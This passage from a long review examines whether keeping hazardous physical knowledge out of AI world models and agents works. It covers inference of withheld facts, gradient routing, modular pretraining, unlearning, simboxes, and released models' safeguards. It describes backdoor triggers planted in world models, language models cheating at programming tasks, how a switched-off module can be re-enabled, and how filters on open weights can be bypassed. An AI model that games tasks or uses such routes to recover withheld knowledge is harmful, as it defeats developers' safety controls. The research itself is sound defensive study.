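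Another task needed many hints. The researchers fine-tuned models on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling the two apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating the exact figure, but those trained on the more biased coin assigned a higher probability to "80 percent". This difference correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

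The city task is easier than a developer's real problem would be, because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, whereas a good filter would also remove the equivalent background knowledge. The coin task is a better comparison in this respect, because the model had to estimate something it couldn't have known, though only a single number. The fine-tuning data were also unusually helpful, with about 5,000 documents on each hidden place and nothing irrelevant. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

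Those models are now old. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tried with both, and its average error on distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were fine-tuned to choose risky options and could later report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that explain new observations with facts from earlier training. Neither kind of test measures how well a current model would recover a censored fact, but both suggest that the original result was not limited to maps.

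*Out-of-Context Abduction* also discusses experiments relevant to using false information to protect a model. In these, language models absorbed more from a source when other training data agreed with it than when other data contradicted it. If world models behave similarly, a developer who added videos with the wrong physics would also have to remove the ordinary videos that contradict them.

An agent can also collect hints while it is running. GPT-3.5 performed worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. Newer models have improved. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), many frontier reasoning models were markedly better than open-weight models at using a structure they had to infer from a prompt, but they did not completely solve the task.

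### Models that stop at a given year

Researchers can test whether a model can work out knowledge missing from its data by training it only on text written before a discovery. Text from before 1914, for example, doesn't contain general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If a language model trained only on that text could derive the theory, that would be strong evidence that filtering out a fact doesn't prevent a model from working it out.

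Researchers have begun to build suitable models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one, and the training data for Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, stops at 1930. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides 13 models trained on scientific papers, patents and web text, with cut-offs at the end of each year from 2013 to 2025. Its developers dated each document by the latest time someone could have written it. They also built a new vocabulary of word fragments for each year, because a vocabulary from a later year could contain traces of later terms. The SciTBERT models fill in hidden words, so they are better suited to analysing a field than to proposing a theory.

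So far, these models have provided little evidence about discovery. *Chronologic* (2026) uses Talkie to study a different skill, how faithfully a language model represents the past. Its results also show why a failed attempt at a discovery would be hard to interpret. Talkie did best in every category when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers. In another set of results, however, the two versions of Talkie scored only 20 and 23 percent on knowledge questions, against 98 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model this weak might reason too poorly to make a discovery that a stronger model with the same cut-off could make.

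A success could also mislead, because the person asking the questions knows the answer and may steer the model towards it, for example by asking whether gravity could affect the passage of time. A fair test would use only questions that someone at the time had reason to ask, and would also count the model's wrong theories.

### Learning from the real world

A robot can learn from real-world experience what was filtered out of its simulator's data. For example, after pouring boiling tea into a cold glass, it can record the result, update its world model and plan with the corrected version.

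Robots can learn quickly from physical experience. In the DayDreamer experiments of 2022, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator built by engineers. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. Other skills would take longer, because walking gives constant feedback and most mistakes do little harm. Still, a developer can't assume that learning from physical experience will be too slow to matter.

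The number of attempts a robot needs to learn an outcome again depends on how reliably that outcome follows an action. If cold glasses nearly always break, the robot will probably find out on its first attempt. If an outcome follows only one time in a hundred, the robot needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If a company pools data from a thousand robots that each make one such attempt a day, the pooled data would show the outcome about ten times a day. The company would then have to filter every new recording before training the shared model on it.

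Some learning methods would make the problem worse. Researchers often give an agent extra reward for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly, because the agent can learn the most from them. A filter creates such situations, so an agent that explored this way could spend much of its time on the subject the developer tried to remove.

Automated laboratories can seek out informative events, which a household robot comes across partly by chance. Software chooses an experiment, robotic equipment carries it out, and the software uses the resulting measurement to choose the next one. It can therefore pick the measurement that best distinguishes between two theories. A machine that can break 50 of the wooden rulers from the earlier example under controlled loads will soon have a good estimate of when one will snap.

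An agent can still experiment only with the materials and equipment it has, experiments take real time, and some outcomes would destroy the robot. A developer can also stop the model from updating after release, check new data before training on it, or require a person to approve each experiment. All of these restrict the agent's actions or later training, whereas a filter on the original data only makes the agent start with less knowledge.

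If watching video turns out not to be enough for an accurate world model, developers will have a strong reason to let agents learn from real interaction, which filtering doesn't cover. Filtering would then apply to less of what agents learn, even though the limits of video seem to favour it.

### How long weak generalisation protects

People can work out withheld knowledge too. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few physicists to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. They had recent doctorates and basic technical support, but no experience with weapons. According to the heavily redacted summary that the US government later released, they produced a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible, though they didn't build anything.

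The result shows that secrecy had depended partly on outsiders lacking the skill to use public information, though one small team is little evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed. Filtering may depend on a similar weakness in models, since the data can contain enough information to recover a withheld fact even when the model reasons too poorly to do so.

This weakness protects most when the withheld cases lie far beyond the rest of the data and depend on facts that permitted cases don't share. The weak transfer between protein families fits this pattern. It protects least when the withheld case lies between familiar ones or combines familiar parts, as many accidents with everyday objects do. In either situation, a brief chance to experiment can remove the protection.

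The evidence on whether withholding knowledge works less well in larger models is mixed. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a larger model was better at new combinations, but neither size nor extra data reliably helped outside the training range. Their largest model was very small by current standards, so the finding about the training range may not hold at the scale of a commercial video generator. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in Treutlein and colleagues' tests, which also suggests that stronger models are better at inference, although they caution that the two models may differ in more than size.

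Changes in model design may matter more than model size. Liu and colleagues needed only small design changes, and developers have a commercial reason to look for others, since a world model that fails outside its training range is a poor simulator for robots. According to Rädsch and colleagues, Physics-IQ already influences how developers build video models. Even if a filtered data set kept the withheld knowledge out of one model, a later model could therefore learn more from the same data. Developers would need to repeat the test for each new architecture, and include a period of real-world practice if the agent will go on learning after release.

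## Experiments with architectures that separate or remove knowledge

A filter removes only the recordings it finds, and nobody can reliably find every recording that teaches a model about a physical hazard. Localisation doesn't require finding them all. It confines the hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Researchers have tried it mainly on language models, so their work is again only an analogy for world models.

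### How gradient routing works

During training, a neural network makes a prediction, and the training program works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Together these corrections form the gradient. Normally, every example changes every part of the network a little. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked some of the corrections, so that examples about a chosen subject mainly changed a chosen part of the network. Their procedure for language models has three steps:

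1. Expand: the developer adds new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: the model trains from scratch, and the whole network takes part in every prediction. On selected words in text from the withheld domain, the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly or not at all, which leaves most of the learning to the new ones.
3. Ablate: the developer deletes the new neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on permitted text to repair the damage.

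Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The knowledge to be removed came from stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were correctly labelled, filtering them out of the training data gave the result that was hardest to undo. When some were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. However, it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the more text the researchers routed, the worse the model got.

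The likely reason is an effect the researchers call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features in the new neurons that help predict text about trees. When the model trains on an unlabelled forest story, those features already predict much of it, so little error remains for the rest of the network to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal state, but that number also became closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

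An experiment with images of handwritten digits showed a weakness of filtering training data. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. When researchers trained one on only five of the ten digits, its compressed code still held enough information to rebuild the five digits missing from its training data. They then trained on all ten, routing 0 to 4 into one half of the code and 5 to 9 into the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half produced nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4, which suggests that half held little information about them. Digits consist of similar strokes, and many hazards involve the same mechanics as ordinary events. Latent world models also compress their observations, so they might still be able to represent a hazardous event that a filter had withheld from training.

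The method was less precise on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed only 20 common terms related to virology, such as "genome". Deleting the chosen neurons harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of virology papers, but a little fine-tuning repaired most of the damage to ordinary text. After further training on two virology documents, the model's loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

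Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent by trial and error in a small grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. In most episodes, the training program had no label showing which of the two the agent had reached. The researchers routed the labelled episodes into two modules and then used only the module for reaching diamonds. With 5 percent of squares labelled, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a similar method to stop language models from cheating at programming tasks. Both experiments removed a behaviour, but an agent can stop doing something without losing the knowledge of how to do it.

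### Results with missing labels and larger models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. They reserved a small part of each layer of the network. In their largest model, this was one of 32 attention heads (units that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training on text labelled as belonging to the withheld domain updates only the reserved part. For some of the harmless text, the reserved part is switched off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network normally.

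To measure how much knowledge leaked into the rest of the network, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, treated Spanish as the withheld domain, and left some of it unlabelled. When they left a fifth unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without labels. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is unusually easy to separate because most of its words don't appear in English.

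Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia was a harder test, because articles on other subjects also contain a good deal of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. With each method, a model with 254 million parameters was about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with at most 5 percent of the computation. The table shows how much each method weakened the model on other subjects, measured as the share of training computation that was in effect wasted.

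| Method | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 67% | −15% |
| Localisation | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures are gains, because the filtered models used the same computation to train on more text about general subjects. Localisation looks better than the broad filter, since it removed more biology and did less damage to the neighbouring subjects. The comparison with the narrow filter is less clear, because localisation removed slightly more biology but did about five times as much damage to those subjects. For a household robot, the equivalent might be losing much of its cooking skill in order to know slightly less about pan fires.

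Recovering the biology took 92 million tokens of biology text after either localisation or the broad filter, 85 million after the narrow filter, and 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Ninety-two million tokens is about two thirds of the biology text in the original training set. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens to undo a medical filter, but the figures aren't really comparable, because a single training step in Shilov and colleagues' test used 260,000 biology tokens and so couldn't have detected such a quick recovery. The test does show that localised knowledge was about as hard to restore as filtered knowledge.

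In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models and several withheld domains at once. They added a small module for each domain to a shared core. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module but only sometimes updates the core. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

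When every document was labelled, the modular model kept and lost about as much as separately filtered models did. Roland and colleagues then labelled only half of the data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a model that has lost nothing scores 1. On the withheld domains, filtering scored 0.85 and the modular model 0.60. That is a large improvement, but the modular model still predicted the withheld text as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training. Some of that ability comes from general knowledge of language. In an easier experiment with children's stories, filtering with perfect labels still left a score of 0.65 on one withheld topic.

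The team repeated the fully labelled experiment at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models on the withheld domains but kept up on everything else, and the modular models performed much like the filtered ones. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, whereas larger ones also learn specialist knowledge that only the withheld text contains. They had the resources for only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and the largest model did suspiciously well on the domain it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to a poorly chosen setting.

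Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the test's design made this result likely. The attacker got about half a million tokens for every model, which was less relative to the original training of the larger ones. Roland and colleagues call this adversary limited and expect that someone with much more data or computation could partly restore even a filtered model.

### One training run, several versions

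The main advantage of localisation over filtering is that one training run produces both a full and a restricted version. With filtering, Roland and colleagues would have needed five runs to get their five versions. The four modules also work in combination, which allows 16 versions in all. A robot maker could then supply a module on structural failure only to demolition firms.

Developers can get much of the same benefit more simply by training a shared model on filtered data and then training a small add-on for each withheld domain. In Roland and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as modules when all the labels were correct. With half of the labels missing, it scored 0.85, no better than filtering. Performance also generally fell when the researchers switched on several add-ons together.

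The full version can be worse than an ordinary model. With the strictest form of Shilov and colleagues' method, it performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the computation, probably because biology text could update so few of its parameters. Letting biology text update a few more parameters greatly improved the full version and still allowed strong removal. A developer who wants both versions to be good therefore has to accept a little more leakage.

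The developer also has to guard the full version, because anyone who steals it gets the hazardous knowledge ready to use. A developer who filters the training data has no such model to lose, although the deleted data may still need protection. A module that is switched off rather than deleted can be switched back on. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's weight back up from zero to one restored the ability completely. If a company sold household robots with the module only switched off, an owner who could alter the software might be able to enable it again.

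A self-learning agent keeps what it learned in practice, so the developer would have to delete the module from the simulator before practice begins and guard every agent that had trained in the full simulator.

It's also unclear whether physical knowledge would separate as neatly as text does. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap heavily. When they deleted a module, the damage was mainly to a small number of specialist words. A shelf's collapse has no equivalent of a specialist vocabulary, because the forces that bring the shelf down also act on it while it stands. Absorption might even make the problem worse, if a module for collapses also absorbed some of the ordinary mechanics of shelves. Knowledge of how a particular kind of wood splits seems more likely to separate, for the same reason it seems easier to filter.

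### Removing dynamics after training

Most developers will start with a model trained without any such separation, and their only option is unlearning. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error. The paper is concerned with privacy, for example when a navigation agent has learned the location of a restricted site. In the first of its two methods, the agent wanders randomly through the environment it should forget, and further training then lowers the rewards it can get there while keeping its behaviour elsewhere the same. The second method changes how that environment responds to actions and retrains the agent on the altered version.

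Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it. This is a poor definition for hazards, because an agent may fail at a task and still have the relevant knowledge, and a robot that performs worse in a kitchen might break more things there. They also use a better test, which checks whether an observer can infer the environment from the agent's behaviour. This resembles the procedure that Richens and colleagues used to recover a world model from an agent's choices. But both of Ye and colleagues' unlearning methods change only the agent's policy, so an agent that still has access to an unaltered world model could relearn what it forgot.

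He and Zhang edit the world model itself, which is harder because a rollout feeds each prediction into the next. Suppose an edit adds an error of at most ε at every step, and one step of the simulation can multiply an existing error by at most L. They show that the total error after H steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If L is 1, old errors neither grow nor shrink, and the limit for ε = 0.01 and 50 steps is 0.5. If L is 1.1, the limit rises to about 11.6. An edit that looks harmless when a developer checks one step at a time can therefore ruin a long rollout.

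The model's running memory causes a separate problem. Each memory state depends on the one before it, so an unwanted event at step 10 of a recording affects the memory at every later step. If a developer deletes only step 10, the model will still have learned from the later steps using a memory that the event altered. He and Zhang therefore treat everything from the unwanted event to the end of the recording as affected.

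During the first training run, they save certain totals for each layer, such as the sum of its inputs, so they don't need the rest of the original data later. They compute the same totals for the affected stretches and subtract them, which leaves the totals for the clean data. They use these to calculate new parameters, starting with the layer where observations and actions enter the memory. After each edit, they run the affected stretches through the model again so that later edits use a corrected memory.

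The tests used three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, which run, walk and hop. In some models, He and Zhang planted a trigger, an extreme sensor reading that made the model predict movement in the wrong direction or a huge false reward. The edit eliminated the false movement predictions on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Walker2d, it reduced them from 91 percent of tests to 8 percent, about the same as in a model that had never seen the trigger. It also reduced false rewards from 95 to 97 points to less than a third of a point.

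Outdated physics was harder to remove. In one test, He and Zhang took a million normal steps and added 100,000 recorded with the body's mass doubled. They then scored how far the model's control favoured normal physics over the outdated kind (higher is better). All rows of the table except the last are for DreamerV1.

| Body | Before the edit | After the edit | Model that never saw the heavy body |
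|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Hopper | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hopper, DreamerV3 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

When the researchers left out the step that edits the memory, the Hopper's score after the edit fell from 0.33 to 0.01, although the triggers still disappeared. This is fairly direct evidence that the memory holds much of a model's information about a body's mass. The researchers call the DreamerV3 test exploratory because it covers one body and one training run. The edit removed both triggers there too, but it barely worked on the change in mass, and the model's errors over 50 steps didn't improve.

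He and Zhang's method removes corrupted or outdated dynamics, and they did not test it on hazardous knowledge. A planted trigger lies far outside the normal data, so an edit can block it without affecting much else. Outdated physics overlaps with normal physics, but the normal recordings supply a correct replacement. A true but hazardous fact has no correct replacement. If a developer removes the knowledge that boiling tea shatters a frozen glass, the model will still predict something when the tea goes in, most likely that the glass survives, and a robot that practised in this model would learn to pour the tea.

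### Simulators that leave the hazard out

A developer could also build a simulator that can't represent the hazard. There are several ways to do this, all of which engineers already use to make simulators faster or more accurate. The results below come from that work, which did not test whether the restriction keeps an agent ignorant of the hazard.

The simplest restriction is a narrow domain. A simulator of one warehouse will teach an agent little about kitchens. Dreamer 4 made poor predictions of a Minecraft region missing from its training data, which is the nearest thing to a test of this restriction, but no agent practised in that region. Narrowing the domain also does not protect against hazards inside it, where a narrow simulator may be more accurate than a general one. In Tran's scenario of an attack on an industrial plant, a simulator that covered only that plant would be the most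 useful to the attacker.

A simulator could also offer protection by recording only coarse states, such as whether a shelf is empty, loaded or collapsed, and not how far it bends. Nayebi's theorem suggests that an agent trained this way could still make good rough decisions. But an agent can combine rough measurements into precise ones. If a simulator records the position of a steadily rolling ball only to the nearest 10 centimetres, a single frame gives little information about its speed, but measurements over 10 metres give the speed to within about 1 percent. Coarseness can even help a model learn, as using fewer bins did in Liu and colleagues' work on orbits. Neither paper tested coarse states as a safeguard.

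Hand-written physics gives the developer the most control, because an agent can't discover a process that the equations leave out. The simulated bodies in He and Zhang's tests can fall over but can't break a leg, so no amount of practice with them would teach an agent how bones fracture. However, the engineer has to include enough mechanics for ordinary tasks, and some hazards follow from that mechanics alone. Leaving a process out also means the agent can't practise avoiding it. Robotics researchers have long used simulators like this, but they omit processes to save effort and computation. Their experience shows that agents can learn useful skills without complete physics, but it doesn't show how much an agent could infer about the missing parts.

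A latent world model that discards detail is the hardest of these to judge. MuZero keeps only what its rewards require, so in principle a developer could choose rewards that never depend on a hazard. To test whether the model had discarded information about the hazard, one could train a small separate model to read it from the main model's internal states, much as Cloud and colleagues used a separate decoder to look for missing digits. If the separate model was powerful enough to find the information but failed to, that would be good evidence that the information was gone. Cloud and colleagues did not run this check on a model of physical events. They did find that a code can represent digits it was never trained on, so a model may keep information its training didn't require.

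### Agents raised in worlds unlike ours

In his 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell made the more radical proposal of raising agents in a "simbox", a simulated world that leaves out certain facts about our own. He suggested historical or fantasy settings without computers or modern science, so that the agents would have no reason to suspect they were in a simulation. Researchers could then watch how the agents treated each other before trusting a similar design in the real world. Cannell mainly wanted to test whether agents have good values, and withholding knowledge was a way to make that test safe and honest.

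Game-playing agents already operate in something like a small simbox. DreamerV3 has no information about the world outside Minecraft and has shown no sign of inferring any. This is little evidence for or against Cannell's proposal, because DreamerV3 is far too limited to reason about where its world came from.

Nick Bostrom raised an objection to this kind of plan in *Superintelligence* (2014), when discussing limits on the information an AI receives. He argued that a sufficiently capable system might infer a great deal from very little. Even without a library of facts, it could study its own code and hardware, which reflect its builders' choices. It might also consider which laws of physics are simplest and work out what kinds of planets and living things they would produce.

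Bostrom's argument is compatible with the data processing inequality, because an agent's own design also carries information about our world, and a preference for simple laws lets it guess well without data. Likewise, in the thrown-ball example, a learner that expects the right kind of law needs very few throws. An agent might well guess the correct law of gravity and still not know how strong the shelves in a particular shop are, so general mechanics is the bigger worry, as it is with filtering. Current models infer far less than Bostrom imagined, although the experiments with orbits suggest that better designs could change that.

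The simbox poses a more immediate problem for robots, because they must eventually work in our world. Suppose a developer trained one in a simulation with half of Earth's gravity, so that it would not learn exactly how real objects fall. The robot would expect a cup dropped from one metre to land after 0.64 seconds, when it actually lands after 0.45, and would reach for it too late. The developer could correct this by training the robot on real recordings, but these would also teach it the physics that the simulation was meant to hide.

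## What developers of released world models do

Companies that release world models try to make their simulators as faithful to our world as they can, which is the opposite of the goal in a simbox. They describe some safeguards, but most of these concern offensive images, privacy or deception, and few affect the knowledge in the model.

Removing hazardous material from the training data can keep a model from learning it. Filters on prompts and outputs only stop some uses of what the model has learned, and access limits only change who can use the model. Companies often say little about their training data, but they may still remove hazardous material and keep the selection private for commercial or security reasons.

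### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that people can explore in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote in *Genie 3* that this raised new safety challenges, and DeepMind at first gave access only to a small group of academics and creators. Parker-Holder and Fruchter did not describe the training data.

Within six months, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) extended access to the model to US subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. Starling Lab (2026) put the price at $250 a month and reported that sessions stopped after 60 seconds, although users could return to the same world. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a later product page, suggests training autonomous vehicles in such worlds, and Waymo has built a driving simulator on Genie 3. The page repeats the company's general commitment to responsibility but gives no details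 of the data.

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to trusted testers on October 27, 2026, and plans to offer it to subscribers and some software developers. Its *Genie 4* page describes more safeguards than the Genie 3 announcement did. The company tested the model to prevent "harmful or malicious content", added guardrails in line with its policies for other models, and puts an invisible watermark in all video and audio. The watermark helps people recognise synthetic footage but does not affect what an agent learns. The company does not define harmful content, so the tests might cover dangerous physical demonstrations. It does not mention physical knowledge as a concern or say whether it left anything out of the training data.

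Developers often put such information in a model card, a short document about how they built and tested a model. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed cards for Gemini, video and robotics models, but none for Genie 3, Genie 4 or SIMA 2. Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, two versions of which have cards. Under safety measures before training, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes using varied synthetic captions so that the model could represent a wide range of concepts, which adds knowledge. The filters and the watermark come after training. Google DeepMind doesn't say which version of Omni it used for Genie 4, so this card is only a rough guide to Genie 4.

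Prompt filters are also poorly suited to agents, which mostly control a world model by pressing keys rather than typing requests. The keys that steer a character towards a shelf may be the same ones that steer it into the shelf, so a filter may be unable to distinguish the two actions from the key presses. A filter on the video would have to detect that the agent was learning something hazardous, even from footage that is neither violent nor obscene, such as a shelf collapsing.

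For now, Genie's technical limits may restrict what an agent can learn about hazards more than its filters do. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that agents in Genie 3 have a narrow range of actions, and that larger changes, such as new weather or objects, come from text prompts and not necessarily from the agent. An agent that can do little but move around won't learn much about breaking things. But these limits are shrinking, and Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*.

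### Cosmos, V-JEPA 2, Marble and GWM-1

NVIDIA selected the training data for Cosmos, its family of open world models for robots and vehicles, with physics in mind. According to the first Cosmos paper, from January 2025, NVIDIA cut 20 million hours of raw video down to about 100 million short clips. To give the model better physical knowledge, it removed poor-quality clips and types of video that could teach unrealistic motion, such as animation and video-game footage. The same filtering could in principle remove footage of hazardous processes, but someone would first have to train a classifier to recognise them, which is harder than recognising animation.

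The Cosmos paper also describes filters around the finished model. Before generation, a list of forbidden words and a language model are used to check the prompt. Afterwards, a classifier checks the frames and another program blurs faces. The prompt filter's categories include weapons, so it may block some requests for hazardous demonstrations. NVIDIA published the weights, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave the filters out. The licence for that release ends users' rights if they bypass a guardrail without a suitable replacement. This will deter companies more than people who already intend harm.

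V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, predicts abstract representations, so there are no images for an output filter to check. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it had never seen. The recordings amount to about 0.006 percent of the video, an even smaller share than the labelled footage Dreamer 4 needed to learn its controls. To improve the model, the researchers selected part of the internet video for its resemblance to existing research collections. Meta published these weights too, so any hazardous knowledge it wanted to withhold would have had to be absent from the model before release.

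World Labs' Marble, released in November 2025, turns text, images or video into a 3D scene that users can export to other software. A robotics developer can load the scene into a conventional physics simulator, whose hand-written equations determine what falls, slides or breaks. The developer gets varied scenery from Marble and could leave a physical process out of the simulator's equations without retraining the model.

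Runway's GWM-1, from December 2025, has separate versions for explorable worlds, talking characters and robotics. The robotics version predicts video of the results of a robot's actions. Companies can use it to train or test robots, so it is more relevant to Bariach's question than the talking-character version. Runway has since released a second version of its model for explorable worlds. Readers can't tell from these features what World Labs or Runway removed from the training data, if anything.

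Developers say the safeguards described here are meant mainly to prevent harmful content, protect people's privacy and make synthetic media recognisable. None of them says the aim is to keep an agent from learning how matter or machines behave. The Evo 2 team, by contrast, named the viruses whose genomes it had left out of the training data and explained why.

### How SIMA 2 learns in a Genie world

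Even if Google DeepMind filtered Genie's training data carefully, an agent could bring the missing knowledge with it. SIMA 2, the company's agent for virtual worlds, is itself a version of Gemini. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, started with a small Gemini model called Flash-Lite and fine-tuned it mainly on recordings of people playing video games. It then learned by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. After this, it could improve in an unfamiliar world without further human demonstrations:

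1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and sets a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 watches the screen and attempts the task with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The game or world model generates the consequences.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts and tries again.

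The SIMA Team first tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in the agent's training data. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter. After several rounds, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. Some of this gain could come from learning what the Gemini judge scores highly, although the team had adjusted the judge's instructions to match human preferences. A separate test, in which people told the agent what to build, provides better evidence. After practising on tasks that Gemini had set, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

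In the Genie 3 experiment, SIMA 2 practised in generated cities and was then tested in generated natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks. Gemini judged the attempts, but the team does not say whether Gemini or people wrote the tasks. Genie 3 had no information about the agent's goal and only generated the results of its actions. The tasks were mostly about finding things, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom. The experiment shows that an agent can apply what it learns in one Genie world to a different one, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent learns how materials behave there.

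SIMA 2 clearly draws on prior knowledge. When someone told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house. It could not have learned the colour of tomatoes from the simulated street. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its previous gameplay instructions had been in English.

Minecraft provides a better test, because the SIMA Team kept the game out of SIMA 2's gameplay training, but Gemini's own training had included plenty of material about it. SIMA 2 completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories. The first SIMA, which had no Gemini model and also wasn't trained on Minecraft gameplay, did so in only two. The team attributes the difference partly to Gemini's general knowledge, but SIMA 2 also had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge.

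Knowledge alone was not enough to act well. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2 percent of tasks in ten virtual worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 percent. The trained agent got much of its knowledge from Gemini and learned the skill from gameplay. An agent might acquire a hazardous ability in the same way, by learning to handle containers in a harmless simulator when it already knows from text which ones are dangerous to open.

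Fine-tuning did not erase much of what Gemini knew. The SIMA Team mixed some of Gemini's original training data with the gameplay to preserve its general abilities. The final agent scored 8 percent lower than the original model in coding, 15 percent lower in mathematics and 20 percent lower in science. This approach would not work for a developer who wanted the agent to lack that knowledge.

Later updates can also add knowledge without further practice. Google DeepMind connected SIMA 2 to Gemini Pro, which watched the game and sent the agent written instructions. Together they built a campfire by following a diagram. Google DeepMind points out that replacing Gemini Pro with a newer model would immediately improve the pair's reasoning. It would also give the agent access to any knowledge the newer model contained. The company's *SIMA 2* (2025) announcement explains that one version's experience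 can help train the next. A developer would therefore have to check recordings of that experience as well as the original data.

The loop gives developers some control. The SIMA Team could change the task setter's instructions to concentrate on weak skills, so a developer could also tell the task setter to avoid a hazardous subject and the judge to give any attempt at it a score of zero. This would restrict what the agent practised, but it wouldn't remove what Gemini already knew, and the agent might still cause an accident during a permitted task and learn from it.

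Gemini models also help run the simulated world in Genie 4. Omni grounds the world's appearance and behaviour, while others help keep events coherent. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks tasks into steps and checks whether each has happened correctly. In a robotics experiment, Google DeepMind had Gemini 4 Argon write a detailed plan for a task and pass the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie generated the scene. A developer who filtered only Genie's video would miss knowledge that reached the simulation as text.

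The text can also override the physics. One prompt on the Genie 4 page describes a robot arm that drips liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. If a simulator shows whatever the text describes, an agent that practises in it may learn about events that a language model made up. Depending on how accurate its knowledge is, the language model could fill a gap in the video model with correct or false information.

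### What the safety survey covers

The October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues cites 163 works and follows a model's predictions through six stages, from the data and the model's memory to planning, action and feedback. They mainly ask how an error in the model's account of the world leads to an unsafe decision. In one of their examples, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path and can't stop in time. Withholding hazardous knowledge falls outside that question, because a prediction can be accurate and still help someone cause harm.

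A filter could also remove the information that distinguishes a safe situation from an unsafe one with the same reward, causing a problem that Wang and colleagues warn about.

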